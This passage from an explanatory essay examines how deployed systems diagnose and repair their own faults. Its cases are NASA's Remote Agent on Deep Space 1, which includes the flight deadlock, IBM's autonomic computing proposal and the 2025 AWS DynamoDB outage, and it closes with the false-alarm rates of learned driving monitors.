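But a model may be too confident in its answers to repair them. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method in which the model checks its answer and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers right, so it never tried again, although at least a quarter of them were wrong on the easier test and more than half on the harder one.

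## The record of deployed systems that diagnose and repair themselves

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the faults. Deployed systems also meet faults that nobody planned, so their records can show whether self-repair works outside the conditions its designers had in mind. Two records are unusually detailed. One covers a NASA program that diagnosed faults on a spacecraft in 1999, and the other a day in 2025 when automatic management at Amazon's data centres failed.

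### How the Remote Agent diagnosed faults

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including an experimental control program called the Remote Agent. Engineers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they could give the Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), written by the team that built and flew the program, describes its three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive turned the schedule into commands, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

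Livingstone had a model of 57 components, including 12 power switches, 12 sensors for those switches, and 8 thruster valves. Each component had a short list of modes. A thruster valve, for example, could be working, stuck closed, or in an "unknown" mode, which was compatible with any behaviour and so covered unforeseen failures. The model was qualitative, so it included the direction each thruster turned the spacecraft but not how strongly.

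After each command, Livingstone predicted what the sensors should read. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them. Suppose a switch sticks once in 1,000 commands and each sensor fails once in 500. The executive commands the switch to turn off, but its position sensor still reads "on" and a second sensor detects a current of 0.3 amps.

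| Explanation | Fits the position reading | Fits the current reading | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position sensor faulty | yes | no | 1 in 500 |
| Switch stuck on | yes | yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors faulty | yes | yes | 1 in 250,000 |

With the position reading alone, a faulty sensor would be twice as likely as a stuck switch. The current reading rules out the first explanation, and a stuck switch is 250 times as likely as the other remaining explanation.

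Livingstone then used the same model to find the easiest way to restore what the executive needed, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. If nothing worked, the executive discarded the schedule, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new schedule from the planner that allowed for the fault. Repairs could have side effects. The mechanisms that pointed the engine and the solar panels shared a circuit board, so resetting the board to fix the engine would briefly disable control of the panels.

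### Simulated faults and real ones

The Remote Agent took control on May 17, 1999. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reports that the software responded correctly to all four simulated faults, which engineers created by feeding it false readings. In one test, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on. The Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn it off, then made a new plan with the camera left on. In another, a device seemed to stop communicating, and the Remote Agent reset its connection.

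A third fault looked like a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could narrow the fault down to two valves but not to one. It didn't need to, because switching to another way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation would compensate for either. (The fourth fault was probably a failed sensor, which Bernard and colleagues list in an earlier version of the test.)

Livingstone's model included these types of fault, and the team had rehearsed them on the ground. The flight therefore showed that the process worked from detection to repair on a real spacecraft, but only for faults the team had anticipated.

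The Remote Agent had an unfamiliar problem the next morning. At about 7 a.m., engineers saw that it hadn't turned off the ion engine when expected. Its executive had stopped working through the plan, although the rest of the program was still running. The engineers gathered information about the problem and then ended the run.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace the failure to two tasks that sent each other signals. One task would check for a new signal and, if there was none, sleep until the next one arrived. In flight, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it. Because the other task was waiting for a signal from the first, neither could continue.

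This error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests. In 1997, Havelund and some of his colleagues had found the same pattern in another part of the executive using a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders in which tasks can run. After that check, programmers wrote the code that failed in flight. Havelund and colleagues later analysed the code over a weekend without being told where the error was, and a model checker reproduced the deadlock.

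The lists that Bernard and colleagues give suggest that the error was outside what the Remote Agent modelled about itself. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware and how it moved. The planner had a small model of the Remote Agent itself, since it scheduled time for its own next planning session. But neither list includes the executive's internal tasks, so Livingstone had no specific hypothesis that would have explained the failure.

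Adding the executive to the model might not have been enough, because Livingstone could only suggest repairs and the executive had to carry them out. The executive also tracked deadlines, so once it had stopped, it could not detect that a step was late. A separate timer set to check that the engine turned off at the planned time could have detected the problem, much as the engineers on the ground did.

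The team ran a shorter test that Friday and met another real fault. A message about the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong, but the error was harmless. The team had known that lost messages could cause trouble, and says that resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the error.

The planner handled a third unexpected event better. The spacecraft's list of target asteroids differed from the one used on the ground, and the planner had to search longer, but it found a correct plan. Three events are too few to estimate a success rate, but all three involved software or data, while Livingstone's model mainly covered hardware.

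Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. Each objective was to demonstrate a capability, such as making a new plan after a simulated failure, so one success was enough. The spacecraft kept its ordinary fault protection, which would have shut down the Remote Agent and dealt with a fault if the Remote Agent had been too slow. For faults that both could handle, the Remote Agent's main advantage was that the spacecraft could carry on with its plan. The flight didn't measure that advantage, because it included no run with the same faults and the Remote Agent switched off.

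### The cost of writing a self-model by hand

People wrote the Remote Agent's models, and getting them right took a lot of work. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, including 233 about the planner and 85 about Livingstone and its model. About 45% of the reports about the planner concerned its model of the spacecraft, and less than 10% concerned its general reasoning software. The whole project cost $8 million, including an early prototype.

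Wrong assumptions about the spacecraft also weakened the tests. The planner's testers had assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Longer turns made schedules harder to fit together, and the planner sometimes ran out of time. After redesigning the test scenario, the team calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of the moments when it might have to replan. Since replanning was the last resort after a failed repair, the team prepared a procedure for handling such a failure from the ground.

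A written model has the advantage that engineers can read it to see which faults it covers, and so can tell that Livingstone's left out the deadlock. A neural network that has learned to predict its own failures doesn't come with a list of the faults it can predict.

### Self-managing computer systems

Data centres have far more parts than a spacecraft, and the parts change constantly. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed giving each component, such as a database or storage device, its own manager program. The manager monitors the component, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which can include a self-model, such as a map of which components depend on which.

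In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and the map of dependencies to infer which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a software developer.

Here the first repair comes before the diagnosis. Reverting to the old version fixes the problem whichever module is faulty, as long as the old version still works. The developer needs the diagnosis to know which module to fix. Kephart and Chess also suggest that a component with an unreliable supplier may switch to another supplier without finding out what went wrong.

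Kephart and Chess's article describes what self-managing systems should do, so it isn't evidence that they are more reliable. Kephart and Chess say that IBM's zSeries servers ran for several decades on average before failing, and credit established fault-tolerance techniques. This figure supports a different approach, because such techniques often rely on spare parts that take over when another part fails, which requires detecting a failure but little knowledge of its cause. However, Kephart and Chess were IBM researchers, and they don't compare the servers with self-managing ones.

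### An outage that the automation could not repair

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure in a system with a similar design. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and many of its services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which AWS updates automatically.

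One program monitors the machines that distribute DynamoDB's traffic and writes plans for which of them to use. Three copies of another program, called the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. On October 19, 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
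2. Meanwhile, the second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address from the record.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all the Enactors from applying further plans.

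The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

The Remote Agent had failed in much the same way. In both cases, a program checked a condition and acted on the result after it had stopped being true. The conditions, whether a signal had arrived and whether a plan was the newest, were partly about the automation itself, so the programs had the right information about themselves but used it too late. Making the check and the action a single step that no other task can interrupt would prevent this. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, set out to recreate a simplified version of the AWS error with the same type of tool that had reproduced the Remote Agent's.

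A monitor that checked whether the record contained at least one address could have detected the failure immediately. But the Enactors couldn't have repaired it, because none of them could apply a new plan. A simple rule against deleting the plan in use would probably have prevented the outage without any diagnosis. After the outage, AWS disabled both programs worldwide until it could fix the error and add protections against incorrect plans.

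### When automatic repair made things worse

Restoring the database didn't end the disruption. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its control of each one regularly, and it couldn't do so during the outage. When the database came back, the software tried to renew control of so many servers that its attempts expired before they finished, and it queued them again. Like the vehicle at the fence, it kept working without making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but eventually restored it by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines running it.

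Automatic health checks, which remove traffic-distributing machines that seem to have failed, caused another problem. That morning, AWS was putting new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some healthy machines alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service.

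A monitor that rarely raises false alarms on ordinary days can still cause a service to lose too many healthy machines at once. Suppose a service has ten machines and needs six. If each machine has an independent 0.1% chance of failing a check by mistake, the chance of losing five or more at once is less than one in a trillion. If a shared network problem raises each machine's chance of failing the check to 50%, the chance of losing five or more rises to 62%.

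At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic response, and healthy machines returned to service. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, although in its overview it says the problem ended at 2:09 p.m., when engineers turned the response back on. This is close to an experiment comparing the same system with and without self-repair. It shows that self-repair was harmful that morning, but not whether it helps on an ordinary day, when more of the machines that fail their checks may really be broken.

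AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one of these traffic-distributing services can remove in such a case. In Anderson and colleagues' condition for when monitoring is worthwhile, D·V > F·I, the limit reduces I, the harm from a false alarm, even if F, the number of false alarms, stays the same. The limit could also reduce V, the value of a correct response, if many machines really fail at once.

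Repairs can also depend on the thing that has broken. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, automatically replaced some of its servers when their login credentials expired. New servers weren't available, so the replacements stalled and left customers unable to use the affected databases. The customer support system could bypass a program that checked customers' accounts if the program didn't respond successfully. But the program responded with invalid data, which the automation didn't detect as a failure, and the support system locked out legitimate customers.

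### Missing successes and missing comparisons

AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact". If its automation removes a broken machine and no customer notices, there is nothing to publish, so readers can't tell whether a published failure was one in ten attempted repairs or one in a million. NASA's reports have the opposite bias because the Remote Agent's builders chose most of the faults and judged the results, although they were open about what went wrong.

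Neither record includes a matched system without the self-model. NASA had only one Deep Space 1. AWS could hardly run a region without automation, since people can't keep hundreds of thousands of records up to date by hand. But it could compare two kinds of automation, for example by using diagnosis in half of its data centres and a simple restart rule in the other half. If it counted every repair, including those no customer noticed, it could calculate a success rate for each. Without such a comparison, the records are most useful for showing how self-repair fails under faults its designers didn't expect.

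### Learned monitors that hand over control

Engineers wrote Livingstone's model, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that its programs learned their models. A learning system could use experience to predict when it is likely to fail. For example, a driving system might predict that its cameras will miss an obstacle and ask a person to take over. The usefulness of such predictions would depend on how often they miss failures, how often they raise false alarms, and how rare failures are.

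Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor matched the best rates in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's driving test, detecting 78.7% of unsafe scenes with false alarms in 4.1% of safe ones. In a million scenes, 100 of them unsafe, it would detect about 79 of the unsafe ones and raise about 41,000 false alarms, or roughly 520 for each unsafe scene detected. A driver would soon learn to ignore it. Real rates could well be worse, since that test relied on clean images for comparison.

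Records of handovers don't directly show the false-alarm rate. If the system fails without warning, a crash or an emergency intervention may reveal it. But if the system hands over control and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false, or the driver may have prevented an accident. Keeping the software running in the background after the handover can show whether it detected the obstacles around the car. This works better for perception than for driving decisions, because a recording can show that the software missed a cyclist, but not how the cyclist would have reacted if the software had been steering.
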